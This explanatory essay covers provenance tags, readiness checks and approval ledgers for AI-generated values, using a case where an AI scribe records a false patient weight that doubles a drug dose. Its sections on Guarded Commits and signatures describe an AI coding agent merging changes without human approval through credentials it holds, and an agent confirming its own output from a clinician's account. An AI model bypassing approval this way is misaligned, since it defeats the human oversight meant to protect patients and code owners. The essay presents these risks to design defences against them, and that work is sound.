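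It can be unclear how to treat an imported value when its origin is unknown. The creatinine value matters as much as the weight. Even with the correct weight of 52 kg, a creatinine of 0.8 instead of 1.0 mg/dL would give a clearance of about 63 and the full dose. If an AI model had misread the laboratory's PDF, the error could cancel out the clinician's correction.

A system could trust values that arrive without a history. *Empty Intersection* points out that SDMX, a standard for official statistics, does something like this. If an observation has no status code, users may assume the code for "normal", which means the source agency has sufficient confidence in it. A system could instead treat every value of unknown origin as generated, but then a clinician might have to confirm dozens of laboratory results, and the weight would be easy to miss among them.

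A workable compromise is to list values of unknown origin separately from unconfirmed generated fields, and let the hospital set a rule for each source. The hospital might require no extra confirmation for results from a laboratory that has stated in writing that no AI model handles them. The receiving software cannot recover a value's history by itself. PASS, an early storage system that collected provenance, had the same problem with data from outside. The remedies were to deduce the origin as well as possible, ask users to annotate it, or have the application supply it.

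Finally, the clinician may press "confirm" next to the 100 mg dose without opening the weight. Under the endorsement model, her confirmation can legitimately raise trust in the dose. But 100 mg is the normal amount and looks right for most patients, so her confirmation is weak evidence that the weight is correct. The software may also use the weight to calculate tomorrow's dose of another drug. It should record that she confirmed the dose, but still mark the dose as depending on an unconfirmed weight. It could save her time by showing the weight beside the dose and letting her confirm both at once, with a separate record for each.

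The exception is when she has weighed the man herself and chosen the dose from that measurement. The dose is then an entered value and no longer depends on the weight the scribe recorded. The software needs a separate way to record this, because a click on a plain "confirm" button looks the same whether she decided independently or only glanced at the value.

### One entry point for every write

None of these rules will hold if a program can write to the file without following them. *Silent Success*, by the independent researcher Dong Hyeon Jeon, documents a system where this happened. The system stores time-stamped sensor readings, looks for faults in them and judges whether repairs have worked. Every row in its main table has a source label, and five of the labels name measuring instruments, such as a temperature probe and a pressure gauge. Jeon traced every row to one of four blocks of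 program output, which established that none of the rows were observations. A separate confidence field did not help, because each label always came with the same confidence, which was "high" for four of the five instruments.

The programs were a simulator and other fixed code, not AI models, but AI output can be mislabelled in the same way. When a person approved a repair, one program wrote a synthetic curve, which the table stored under a temperature probe's name. A verification routine then used 24 values to judge whether the repair had worked, and the system itself had written all of them. Approving a repair could therefore help produce the evidence that the repair had worked. Something similar would happen in the clinic if confirming the dose made the software save 72 kg as a measured weight. The next scribe could then cite that number from the record as evidence.

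Jeon counted twelve independent routes by which programs wrote data into the system, none of which passed through a point that checked the rows. Jeon concludes that a tag is only a convention until every write has to go through a single entry point that enforces it. Adding the tags later is a poor substitute. In *Empty Intersection*, Jeon found that the stored fields alone could only partly determine how a row had arisen, because the rule for deciding needed two constants that were not in the data.

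Jeon also built such an entry point and replayed 194,620 recorded rows from the same system through it. For each row, the entry point checked whether the program that produced it was known, whether that program had a declared method for making its values, whether that method had an agreed label, and whether the required fields were present. It refused 3,070 rows, all because the program that produced them was unknown. But it admitted all 32 rows that the system's two verification decisions had used. Those rows came from known programs but still contained no observations.

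When Jeon changed the two decisions to accept only observations, both went from "pass" to "undetermined" because no observations were available. An entry point can ensure that the 72 arrives tagged as "generated", but the tag protects the patient only if something checks it before the drug is dispensed. The evidence is narrow because Jeon both made the recommendations and tested them, using a frozen copy of one anonymised system rather than a live one. It shows how tags can fail but doesn't measure how often.

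The test's entry point took each row's label from a register of known programs instead of using the label already in the row, and the clinic should do the same. The instrument rows all had labels, so a check that only required a label would have accepted them. The scribe's account should be able to write only "generated" values and the formula's account only "computed" ones. Database permissions would have to block every other way to write values, including an engineer's repair script. Pasted text would still get past these controls, because it arrives under the doctor's login even when the scribe wrote it. The text editor therefore has to record the paste before the entry point receives the text.

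## How does the readiness check decide whether an action may proceed?

The readiness check examines the fields an action uses and every field that went into them. It stops the action if any of these fields holds generated content that nobody has confirmed in its current version. It also stops the action if the file fails an ordinary test, for instance because a value is missing or a weight is outside the plausible range.

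Let F be the set of fields an action uses, and let D(F) contain those fields plus every field they derive from, directly or through other fields. The blocking set is:

B = every field in D(F) that is generated and has no valid confirmation of its present version

The action may proceed only if B is empty and every field in D(F) passes the ordinary tests. B is the union of the sets U(x) from the previous section over all fields x in F, so software that already tracks unconfirmed dependence only needs to combine those sets to get B.

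Someone has to decide what belongs in F. Releasing the drug in the dosing file obviously uses the dose. It also uses the history summary, because the pharmacist checks the summary for reasons not to give the drug. The summary therefore needs a confirmation, even though no number depends on it.

In pseudocode, the check looks like this:

```
check(action):
    queue = the fields the action uses
    seen, blocked, faults = empty sets
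    while queue is not empty:
        take a field x out of queue
        if x is in seen, go on to the next field
        add x to seen
        if x is missing, out of range, or computed from old inputs:
            add x to faults
        if x is generated and no valid confirmation matches hash(x):
            add x to blocked
        add the fields x derives from to queue
    if blocked and faults are both empty: proceed
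    otherwise: stop, and show both lists
```

The test for old inputs catches a dose that the software calculated from an earlier weight and never recalculated. Here is the check at three moments in the life of the dosing file:

| Moment | Weight | Clearance | Dose | Blocked fields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe has just drafted the file | 72 kg, generated | 70 mL/min | 100 mg | Weight, history summary | Stop |
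| The clinician has typed 52 and confirmed the summary | 52 kg, entered | 51 mL/min | 50 mg | None | Proceed |
| The scribe reprocesses the recording and overwrites the weight | 62 kg, generated | 60.3 mL/min | 100 mg | Weight | Stop |

The overwritten weight puts the clearance just above the cut-off of 60, which doubles the dose. The summary stays confirmed during the last step because its text has not changed.

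The rule lets through typing errors as well as false values that someone has confirmed. If a nurse mistypes a weight of 62, the value is tagged "entered" and needs no confirmation. A hospital worried about this has to add a separate requirement, such as a second measurement.

A file can also contradict itself even when every field passes. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, describes a software release in which the records supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, but the report gave a score of 100. Every automated test had passed because each covered only one part. Liu proposes recalculating important results from the original records, using code separate from the code that produced them, and blocking the release if the results differ, however good the other scores are. The readiness check could do the same by recalculating the dose and comparing it with the one on the pharmacy's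 label. Liu's cases all come from Liu's own systems, and nobody has yet tested whether the full scheme catches more errors than existing checks.

Software can also run a check before it stores anything. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes such a check for official decisions. Every claim a model drafts must point to admissible evidence or be labelled an "assumption", which a person has to approve. Fixed code rejects drafts that break this rule, and the model tries again. This would stop a weight with no source from entering the file unnoticed. It can't replace the later check, because a value may change after it is stored. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and an argument from its rules, not with measurements.

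### Guarded Commits

Even a correct check achieves little if the software can act without running it. *Guarded Commits* gives the example of an AI coding agent that proposes a change to a program, which a reviewer then approves on a separate page. If the agent's own process holds the credential (a secret such as an access token) for merging the change into the protected code, the agent can merge it without the approval. Before agents, the person who approved a merge typically held the credential too.

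The design makes approval part of the workflow's record. A plan describes the work as a graph of steps, each of which retrieves material, verifies it, asks for human review or carries out the action. Each human review step is called a "barrier". Its definition specifies the action it protects, the qualifications the reviewer needs, the evidence she must see, and whether she may approve, edit or reject.

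The reviewer's decision goes into an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The entry identifies the reviewer, her credentials, the evidence she was shown, the policy version and the time. The adapter, the component that performs the action, must find a matching entry before it acts.

At the start of each run, a separate transaction manager fixes the policy version and the part of the ledger that the run may rely on. The adapter then acts only if four conditions hold:

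1. The path that the workflow actually took includes a barrier of the kind the plan requires for that path. An approval on a different branch does not count, and the language model never supplies the account of the path.
2. The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state that the manager fixed at the start.
3. The item that the adapter is about to use has the same hash as the item in the approval.
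4. A reused or automatic decision has passed additional tests.

For the dosing file, the path condition would stop an "urgent order" route that skipped the confirmation screen. The hash condition would stop the change from 52 to 62 kg, even if it happened seconds before release.

Edits complicate the hash condition because the approved text differs from the one the reviewer was shown. The system therefore stores separate hashes of the draft, the edit and the result. Before the system adds the entry to the ledger, fixed code applies the edit to the draft and verifies that this produces the result. For the clinician's correction about kidney disease, the entry would contain the hashes of the scribe's paragraph, her one-word change and the corrected paragraph. The adapter may use only the corrected paragraph, and any later change invalidates the approval.

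The system can reuse an earlier approval if the policy version is the same, the new case is identical to the old one after both are put in a standard format, and the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the current requirement. It then writes an entry for the new case that points to the original decision. A reused approval cannot itself be reused, so every such entry points directly to a human decision or to an automatic rule that the policy permits.

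This works only if the adapter alone holds the credential for the action. In the clinic, the prescribing screen and the scribe could request a release, but only the readiness check would be able to send the release order to the dispensing system. *Guarded Commits* suggests enforcing this with short-lived tokens tied to one approved item, network rules that block every other route, or a sandbox that keeps the credential away from the agent. It leaves open whether a particular agent system can do so, and notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials.

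The design also deals with crashes. If the ledger has an approval but the outside system fails to respond, the adapter tries again with an identifier derived from the approval's hash. A dispensing system that recognises the identifier would not release the drug twice, but one that ignores it could give the patient two doses from one valid approval.

### How well the approval records worked

*Guarded Commits* evaluates its system by replaying 271,035 public records of past decisions from three workloads. These are code changes that AI agents proposed, machine translations of Wikipedia articles that people edited before publication, and AI writing suggestions that people accepted, changed or rejected. The replay measures how many human reviews the system could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's.

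| Workload | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse | Disagreement | Reviews skipped by reuse and automatic rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement columns show disagreements as a share of all decisions, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Among only the skipped reviews, counting reuse and rules together, the person had decided differently in about 1% of cases for code, 42% for translation and 38% for writing suggestions.

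Much of the disagreement in translation came from one automatic rule, which skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources that passed checks on vocabulary and structure. In about 63% of the reviews it skipped, the person had made a different decision. The researchers could trace the problem to this rule because the ledger records the reason for every decision. Not all of these disagreements were errors, since in some cases the translator had only smoothed the wording or moved a phrase.

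Cases involving writing suggestions were matched by the preceding text and the prompt template, but apparently not by the suggestion itself. That may explain part of the disagreement, since a person can accept one suggestion and reject another at the same point in a text. A clinic that reused confirmations would run a similar risk if it matched cases only by patient and field.

The researchers also tested the path condition on 999 synthetic plans, with injected faults such as a missing barrier, the wrong kind of barrier, or a barrier that covered only some branches. The validator made no mistakes. This shows that the algorithm handles the faults it was built for, but an agent might still find a way around it in practice. In another test, the system reproduced the stored hash for all 252,386 records that had the necessary content.

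The test of reuse left out one of its conditions because the public records contained no reviewer credentials. The researchers claim only that the design is feasible, and they did not compare it with an existing approval process such as GitHub's. They also state that a valid entry does not show that the reviewer decided correctly.

A clinic could satisfy all four conditions with a single approval of the whole prescription, even if the screen never showed where the weight came from. The guarantee holds only if someone has listed the weight's source as required evidence. The field-by-field rule makes that source harder to leave out, and the adapter makes the rule harder to bypass, so the two are best used together.

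A clinic can test the combination before relying on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to trace an action from approval to the final change and to check that a modified action requires new approval. A tester could confirm a weight, change it, and then try every available way to release the drug.

### Abstention, thresholds and a separate judge

Three other designs also prevent a language model from approving its own output, but they involve people at different points.

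*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a billing design that abstains when it lacks a sound basis for a decision. Fixed code looks up the fee rules in force on the treatment date and checks quantities and forbidden combinations. A language model then judges whether the doctor's notes support each item on the bill, contradict it, or lack required information. To call an item supported or contradicted, the model must quote the notes, and fixed code checks that the quotation appears there word for word.

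The basis for an item is incomplete if a quotation is missing, an answer is invalid or a request still fails after one retry. Fixed code then derives the result for the whole bill. It rejects the bill if there is a contradiction or a broken rule. Otherwise, an incomplete basis makes the bill "not evaluable", and missing documentation makes it "insufficient". The system accepts a bill only if every item has support and all the rule checks pass.

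Hölter and colleagues tested the design on 36 synthetic bills with four models, and compared it with giving each model the whole task in a single request:

| Model | Correct, with contract | Correct, single request | Wrongly accepted, with contract | Wrongly accepted, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
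| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 144) | 111 | 118 | 6 | 16 |

The contract gave fewer correct results overall but also accepted fewer bad bills. Nearly all of the reduction in accepted bad bills came from MedGemma, so it shouldn't be expected from every model. The quotation requirement overturned 21 judgements, 19 of which had been right. These totals include a variant of the test without explicit documentation requirements. In one case, the notes stated that the doctor had not performed an examination. Gemma correctly found a contradiction but gave no quotation, so the system called the bill "not evaluable" instead of rejecting it.

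Giving the models a list of the details the notes had to contain helped more consistently. With the list, the four models together recognised missing information in 44 of 56 judgements, compared with 29 without it. The evidence is preliminary because each model ran once, an AI model helped draft the cases, and no human reviewers took part.

The same approach would help when a scribe invents a weight, because the scribe could not quote one from the transcript, but it would not help with a transcription error, because the quotation would match the faulty transcript.

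*BatteryLake*, the system for curating battery data, uses the model's confidence to decide which values people review individually. Values at or above a threshold pass automatically, and the others go to a reviewer. If reviewers make no mistakes, the share of all values that are wrong after review is:

share accepted automatically × error rate among those values

For example, if 80% of 1,000 values pass automatically and 2% of those are wrong, 16 errors get through and people have to review the other 200 values. A higher threshold should let fewer errors through but leave people more values to review. The threshold is higher for fields that identify a battery, such as its chemistry and capacity, than for descriptive fields. The data must also pass 26 rules, some of which test physical plausibility, such as whether a voltage makes sense for the battery's chemistry.

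The paper describes values that pass automatically but also says that no row enters the collection unconfirmed. This is probably because the reviewer's final attestation counts as confirmation of everything in the file, which is much weaker than a decision about each value. The paper reports no measured results for the human review, so it is unclear how many errors the thresholds or the attestation let through. Its catalogue lists 41 datasets, 12 of which had completed the whole process.

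Confidence is a poor reason to skip a confirmation for the dosing file. If a man clearly mentions his old weight of 72 kg, the scribe may assign that figure very high confidence. The formula also assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a clinic would have to measure whether this holds for its own scribe and patients.

Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, give the decision to a solver, a program that tests data against logical rules. ETCS is the European Train Control System, which relies on data about speeds, distances and the positions of trackside equipment. In their proposal, a language model drafts rules and suggests changes to the data, the solver checks them, and an engineer confirms the result. Under one rule, the solver reports any two track beacons in the same group that are less than 5 metres apart.

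The researchers ran 42 rules on a dataset with deliberate errors. The data passed 28 rules and failed 7, and each failure matched a planted error. The dataset contained nothing to test for the other 7 rules, which the solver reported as a separate result. The researchers also ran three further rules on a small database from a train simulator and found no problems. These results suggest few false alarms but are weaker evidence about missed errors. Only 43 of the 147 rules the researchers collected from the official specifications can be tested on the available track data, and they had written 22 of those.

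The readiness check should likewise have a separate result for "nothing to test", and treat it as a fault when the test is required. If the weight is missing, a range test that looks for bad weights will find none, and a careless programmer may count that as a pass.

In this design, people also review the tests themselves. Lecomte and Germain list eight things for them to check, including whether a rule matches the official text and whether a reported failure comes from bad data or a bad rule. This matters because the solver would enforce a wrong rule as strictly as a correct one. In the clinic, someone has to check the dosing rule before the software applies it to every patient. Lecomte and Germain leave the results of the human review for a later paper, so their evidence covers the solver but not the engineers.

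### Approvals that go out of date

Comparing hashes is enough to detect that someone has changed an approved value. In software development, OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends a simple version of this safeguard, which cancels approvals when new changes arrive, partly because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before a merge.

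An approval can also become outdated even when the approved item stays the same. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the site marks an approval as stale if the "merge base", the common starting point of the two versions of the code, changes. The reviewer approved the differences between those versions, and these may change when the merge base does.

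A new creatinine result similarly invalidates any confirmation of the dose in the dosing file, because that dose was calculated from the old value. The clinician's confirmation of the weight is still valid. The invalid confirmation is easy to miss if the new dose is the same as the old one. The confirmation of a computed value should therefore cover the versions of its inputs as well as the result.

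A patient's condition sometimes changes while the file stays the same. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this problem in simulations of automatic control systems, such as a sensor network and a service that assigns computing jobs. They checked whether a proposed action was acceptable, then checked the same action against the system's state eight steps later. The answer had changed in between 5.3% and 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. In two of the five systems, the rate was already near 48% after one step.

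They then tested a way to estimate how long an approval lasts. Leaving aside an upper limit and a safeguard against division by zero, the formula is:

lifetime = distance from the safety limit ÷ average size of recent changes

Suppose the man's clearance is 51 mL/min and has recently changed by about 1.5 mL/min a day. At that rate it could rise the 9 mL/min to the cut-off of 60 in six days, so the approval of the half dose would last that long. If his clearance were 58.5, the approval would last one day. A fixed three-day deadline would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second.

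After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that had been correct were no longer valid. When the check used estimated lifetimes for approvals, the range fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of this drop could come from blocking more actions, although in the sensor network the method let no expired approvals through and the system performed as well on average as before. The formula only gives an estimate, and a sudden kidney injury would change a patient's condition faster than it predicts. In the main test, a fixed program gave the approvals instead of a person.

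Shraga and colleagues count an approval's age from the time of the observation, not the time of the approval, and this rule applies directly to the clinic. If a nurse weighed the man on Monday and the clinician confirms the weight on Friday, it is already four days old, though a system that counted from her confirmation would treat it as new.

### Which fields to confirm, and whether to group them

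The rule requires confirmation only for generated fields that the action uses or depends on, because most generated fields in the patient's record have nothing to do with the drug. A hospital can narrow the list further by exempting fields where an error could not change the action. If the man in the example had a creatinine of 0.5 mg/dL, the formula would give him the full dose at any weight above about 31 kg. His weight would hardly matter for this dose, though it might matter for another drug. The exemption should therefore apply only to this action, and the weight should stay marked as unconfirmed.

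This kind of calculation works only for numbers. No comparable method identifies which sentences in the history summary could change the decision, which is another reason to give important facts their own fields.

Confirming fields one by one gives the clearest record, but it takes time and encourages automatic clicking if the list is long. A single button for the whole file is faster, but the record shows little about which values the clinician considered. Liu limits approvals by scope, so that approving one item cannot authorise the release of everything around it. Clicking a button labelled "confirm summary" should not count as confirming the weight.

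Grouping fields makes sense when they rest on the same evidence and a person can check them at a glance. Three details from one sentence of the recording could share a screen and a button, as long as the software stores a separate confirmation for each. The weight should stay out of the group because an error in it can double the dose. Low-risk descriptive fields could go into a larger group, much as *BatteryLake* sets looser thresholds for them.

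### Timeouts and emergencies

The software should never treat the clinician's silence as approval. Hölter and colleagues apply this principle to their language model, so a timeout can never lead to a "supported" result. The software should also not treat an action as approved if the readiness check crashes or cannot reach the ledger.

In the simulations by Shraga and colleagues, each system had a fallback action for when an approval expired. A clinic needs one too, because blocking a drug order can also harm a patient. Ten minutes after the block, for instance, the software could alert a second clinician, and after twenty it could call the pharmacist. The hospital should set these times separately for each kind of drug, since an antibiotic for a severe infection can't wait as long as a routine prescription.

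In an emergency, there may not be time even for that. Someone then needs to be able to override the check, and the software needs to record the override differently from a confirmation. If the only way to get the drug is to press "confirm", a clinician in a hurry will press it, and the record will falsely show that she accepted the weight.

Code review offers a modest precedent for overriding a check. GitHub's *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* (2016) says that anyone who dismisses a review must give a reason, a rule meant to keep people from bypassing required reviews for convenience. GitHub's *Restrict review dismissals with protected branches* says that a project can limit the power to dismiss reviews to certain people or remove it. In a hospital, removing the power to override would be reckless, but limiting it to clinicians who may prescribe the drug is reasonable.

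The override record should contain the clinician's name, the time, her reason, the exact dose and the fields that were still blocked. In the dosing example, the reason might be "severe infection, patient too ill to weigh", with the weight of 72 kg listed as unconfirmed. The order should still go through the component that holds the credential, because a separate emergency route would soon become a way around the check. The override should cover only this one release. The weight keeps its "generated" tag and stays unconfirmed, so the check will stop the next dose unless someone has weighed the patient.

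## Why record confirmation as a human act?

When the clinician presses "confirm" beside the weight of 72 kg, the software can record her decision by changing the weight's tag from "generated" to "human". Alternatively, it can keep the tag and add a separate record of who accepted the value, when, in what role, and what the screen showed.

The first design is simpler. Everyone downstream sees one word, and the readiness check only has to look for fields still tagged "generated". A pharmacist might reasonably care more about whether a colleague stands behind the 72 than about which program typed it. The case for the second design goes like this:

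1. The scribe wrote the 72 at 10:42:07. Approval nine minutes later can't change that, so a tag that now reads "human" is false.
2. Somebody has to be able to answer for the value, which means explaining why they accepted it and facing consequences if they had no good reason. The word "human" doesn't identify anyone who could do this.
3. If the patient comes to harm, an inquiry needs both facts. With only the origin, the hospital may replace the scribe and never learn that its confirmation screen hid the evidence. With only the clinician's name, it may retrain her and leave a faulty scribe running.
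4. The two facts also change separately. The clinician can withdraw her confirmation tomorrow, but the scribe will still have written the 72. The software therefore needs a place for each.

Because of the false tag in step 1, a search under the first design for every weight from a faulty version of the scribe would miss the weights that clinicians had confirmed. Those are the weights that passed the readiness check and went to the pharmacy.

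Some reviewers of AI-written mathematics record both facts in one label. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes three codes for review reports: H for a report that a person wrote without significant AI help, HA for one with disclosed AI help, and AH for an AI-led analysis that a human reviewer has independently checked, adopted and taken ownership of. A report coded AH stays AI-led after the reviewer adopts it. One label can work for a finished report with an identifiable reviewer, but for a weight that may change tomorrow it would have the same faults as the combined code that HL7 removed, which had no room for a name, a time or a version.

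### What an electronic signature records

The FDA has required something like the second design since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out when the agency treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. It covers electronic records that FDA rules require, such as those of drug manufacturers, so adopting any of it would mostly be voluntary for an ordinary clinic.

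*Signature manifestations*, in the government's online eCFR text as of 5 June 2026, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All three must also appear on any screen or printout of the record.

The third item matters most for the dosing file. The rule lists authorship separately from approval and responsibility, so a person can sign for something without claiming to have written it. The clinician's signature on the weight would mean "responsibility", and the scribe would remain the author.

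Companies do not always state clearly what a reviewer's signature means. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, printed a question from a company whose documents often had up to ten reviewers. An auditor had objected that the company gave the reviewers' names and titles but did not define what each one was responsible for reviewing. Ten such signatures may offer less assurance than one, since each reviewer can assume that someone else checked the numbers.

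Several other parts of the Code of Federal Regulations rule carry over well:

- The software must link a signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. In the dosing file, the hash does this job.
- A signature belongs to one person, who may not share it or pass it on. A login that a whole ward uses could not sign.
- Changes to a record must not obscure earlier entries. Overwriting "generated" with "human" would do exactly that, unless the software kept the old tag somewhere else.
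- A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. During one continuous session, the signer gives both for the first signature and at least one for each later signature, so every signing remains a separate act.

But the rule does not require a record of what the signer saw. A clinician could sign for the weight, with her name, the time and the word "responsibility" all recorded as required, even if the software never showed her any of the transcript.

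### What three recent proposals add

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from what a later reader needs to do with a decision. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
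2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?

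Question 7 is about an easy mistake to make with the weight. A nurse who sees "confirmed" may think the weight was measured, when a clinician only accepted a number from a conversation. Brandes describes a more general version of the second design, which treats a model's output as evidence and requires a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule.

Brandes used content moderation to test how well these questions can be answered from real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a post or an account, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms. A language model graded the answers and Brandes checked the grades.

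All 25 statements gave full information about who had decided and what restriction resulted, but 18 had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule, although the database has a field for it. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through the coding, 24 lacked this explanation. None of the statements included information about whether anyone could repeat the decision. None gave a route for challenging it, partly because the database has no field for one. Under the law, that information belongs in the notice to the user, and Brandes did not examine those notices.

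One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so the statement would upload.

The sample of 25 is tiny compared with the 4.7 billion statements in the database, 23 of the 25 came from a single day, and no second person repeated the coding. The result is still a useful warning for anyone designing a confirmation screen. If the software requires a free-text reason, many clinicians will probably type "checked" or "ok". It is better for the software to record what it can automatically, such as which evidence it displayed and for how long.

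Brandes also tested how far software can check such a record. Fixed code can find an empty field or contradictory dates, but it can't distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase or determine whether the record is true. In one test, Brandes changed the dissenting vote to agreement in an invented record of a disputed label, and the false record passed every check. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written would have exposed it. The clinic should therefore store its log of on-screen content where clinicians and their managers cannot edit it.

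*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* focuses more on how a reviewer reached a decision. It objects to one-click approval because the record then shows that a person approved, but not what they checked. It proposes storing each rejection, addition and authorization as a separate event with a reason, along with the versions of the model, the prompt and the glossary of technical terms. An organisation could then see which AI agent's arguments its reviewers reject most often.

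A confirmation record should include what the screen showed as well as the data. In the paper's worked example, two labels for a temperature sensor were almost tied, with margins of 0.045 and 0.044. After rescaling, the software displayed them as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could easily take for near certainty. An investigator with only the stored margins would not see how the screen might have misled the reviewer. The paper also reports that its reference software overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, so the software does not yet keep the complete history the design calls for.

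*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) covers a much longer process, in which a researcher and an AI produce and check a result together. Its "dialog report" picks out the turns that changed the direction of the work, quotes the decisive words from each, and lists the human's and the AI's contributions in separate columns. It also counts how often each corrected the other. The report deliberately omits an overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final acceptance have no common unit. For the same reason, labelling the history summary in the dosing file "80% human" would be meaningless if the other 20% contained the false statement about kidney disease.

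Brandes's ten questions are the best starting point for a single number like the weight. If the clinician disagrees with the scribe, the event log from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* should be added. A full dialog report would be excessive. None of the three papers measured whether its records lead to better decisions.

### A confirmation record for the weight

Suppose the clinician accepts the false weight. The record could look like this, with an invented name, times and hash:

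| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Weight, version 1: 72 kg |
| Hash | 7c1e… |
| Origin | Generated by AI scribe, version 4.2 |
| Person and role | Dr Helen Marsh, prescribing clinician |
| Time | 10:51:33 |
| Decision | Accepted without change |
| Meaning | Takes responsibility for using 72 kg as the patient's present weight in this dose |
| Shown on screen | The value, its origin tag and the transcript line "seventy-two kilos" |
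| Opened | Nothing further; recording at 6 min 14 s not played |
| Basis | Patient's own statement |
| Date of weighing | Unknown |
| Does not establish | That anyone weighed the patient |
| Valid for | This prescription, while version 1 is the current weight |
| To challenge | Any clinician or pharmacist can reopen the field and request a weighing |

Dr Marsh only has to supply the decision, the basis and the date of weighing, and she can choose each from a short list. The software fills in the rest. The transcript line alone doesn't show where the error came from, but an investigator can find out by playing the recording. The investigator can also see that Dr Marsh did not play it.

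Recording that the date is unknown might help prevent harm. A pharmacist who reads that nobody knows when the patient was last weighed has a reason to ask for the patient to be weighed again.

### "A click does not prove that anyone checked"

This is true, and no entry in the record changes it. The software can show that the transcript line was on screen for four seconds, but not that Dr Marsh read it or compared it with the thin man in front of her.

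The record is useful even if it does not prove that anyone checked the content. It identifies the person an inquiry should question and gives the inquiry something to compare with her answer. If she says she listened to the recording, the inquiry can see from the log that she did not. The clinic can also look for patterns in the records before a patient is hurt. For example, a clinician who accepts 400 generated weights in a row, each within a second, is probably not reviewing them.

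The clinic must not count confirmations as evidence of accuracy. If it reported to management that "99% of generated values were human-verified," the figure would show only that people had pressed the button for those values.

### "Software can press the button"

An AI agent that works inside a clinician's account could confirm its own output. A user code and password do not prevent this if the agent has access to both.

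Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, propose a technical answer. The authors work at Aerendir Mobile, and their system ties a digital signature to evidence that a living person was holding the phone:

1. An app on the phone calculates the hash of the file.
2. The phone's motion sensors record for about one second. A hand that seems still makes tiny movements that come from human motor control, and a program looks for these.
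3. If the program finds them, the phone's secure hardware signs the hash with a key that cannot leave the phone.
4. Anyone can later check the signature against a public register of keys, which also lists the keys that are no longer valid.

Every signature needs a new motion check, so an agent can't reuse an old check. The whole process took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on the two phones tested, mostly to record sensor data.

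In earlier work that the paper cites, the motion check wrongly accepted about 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android phones and none of 40,000 on iPhones. The app allows ten requests a minute. A script that kept trying at that limit, with the same chance of success as the Android attempts, would get a false signature roughly every 11 hours. That would be a nuisance in a clinic, but it is too slow for a script to approve content in bulk unnoticed.

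Gharib and colleagues state that a signature of this kind doesn't identify the person or prove that they reviewed or understood the file, that a human created it, or what time it was. The design also assumes that nobody has tampered with the app, because the secure hardware protects the key but relies on the app to run the motion check. Since the check needs no deliberate gesture, a program could apparently request a signature while the owner was holding the phone to read a message.

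A clinic could combine the two kinds of signature. A personal login would supply the name, the clinic's own server would supply the time, and the motion check would provide evidence of a living person. This would make it much harder for the scribe to confirm a weight it had entered itself, but Dr Marsh could still press the button without looking at the weight.

### "The signer takes the blame for a system she cannot control"

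In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described how the human nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a case in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug combination and the hospital blames the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category that he had no means to check.

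This objection is harder to answer than the one about clicks, because a good confirmation record makes it easier to find someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes Elish on an autopilot that had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the only possible failure was the pilot's. The AI scribe could be cleared of blame in the same way. It is supposed to produce a draft for review, and it did, so the error would be attributed to Dr Marsh.

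The second design at least protects her more than the first. If the software had changed the tag to "human", the false weight would appear in the file to be her own. Because the second design keeps the original tag, she can point out that the scribe supplied the number and that the screen showed her one line of transcript to check it against.

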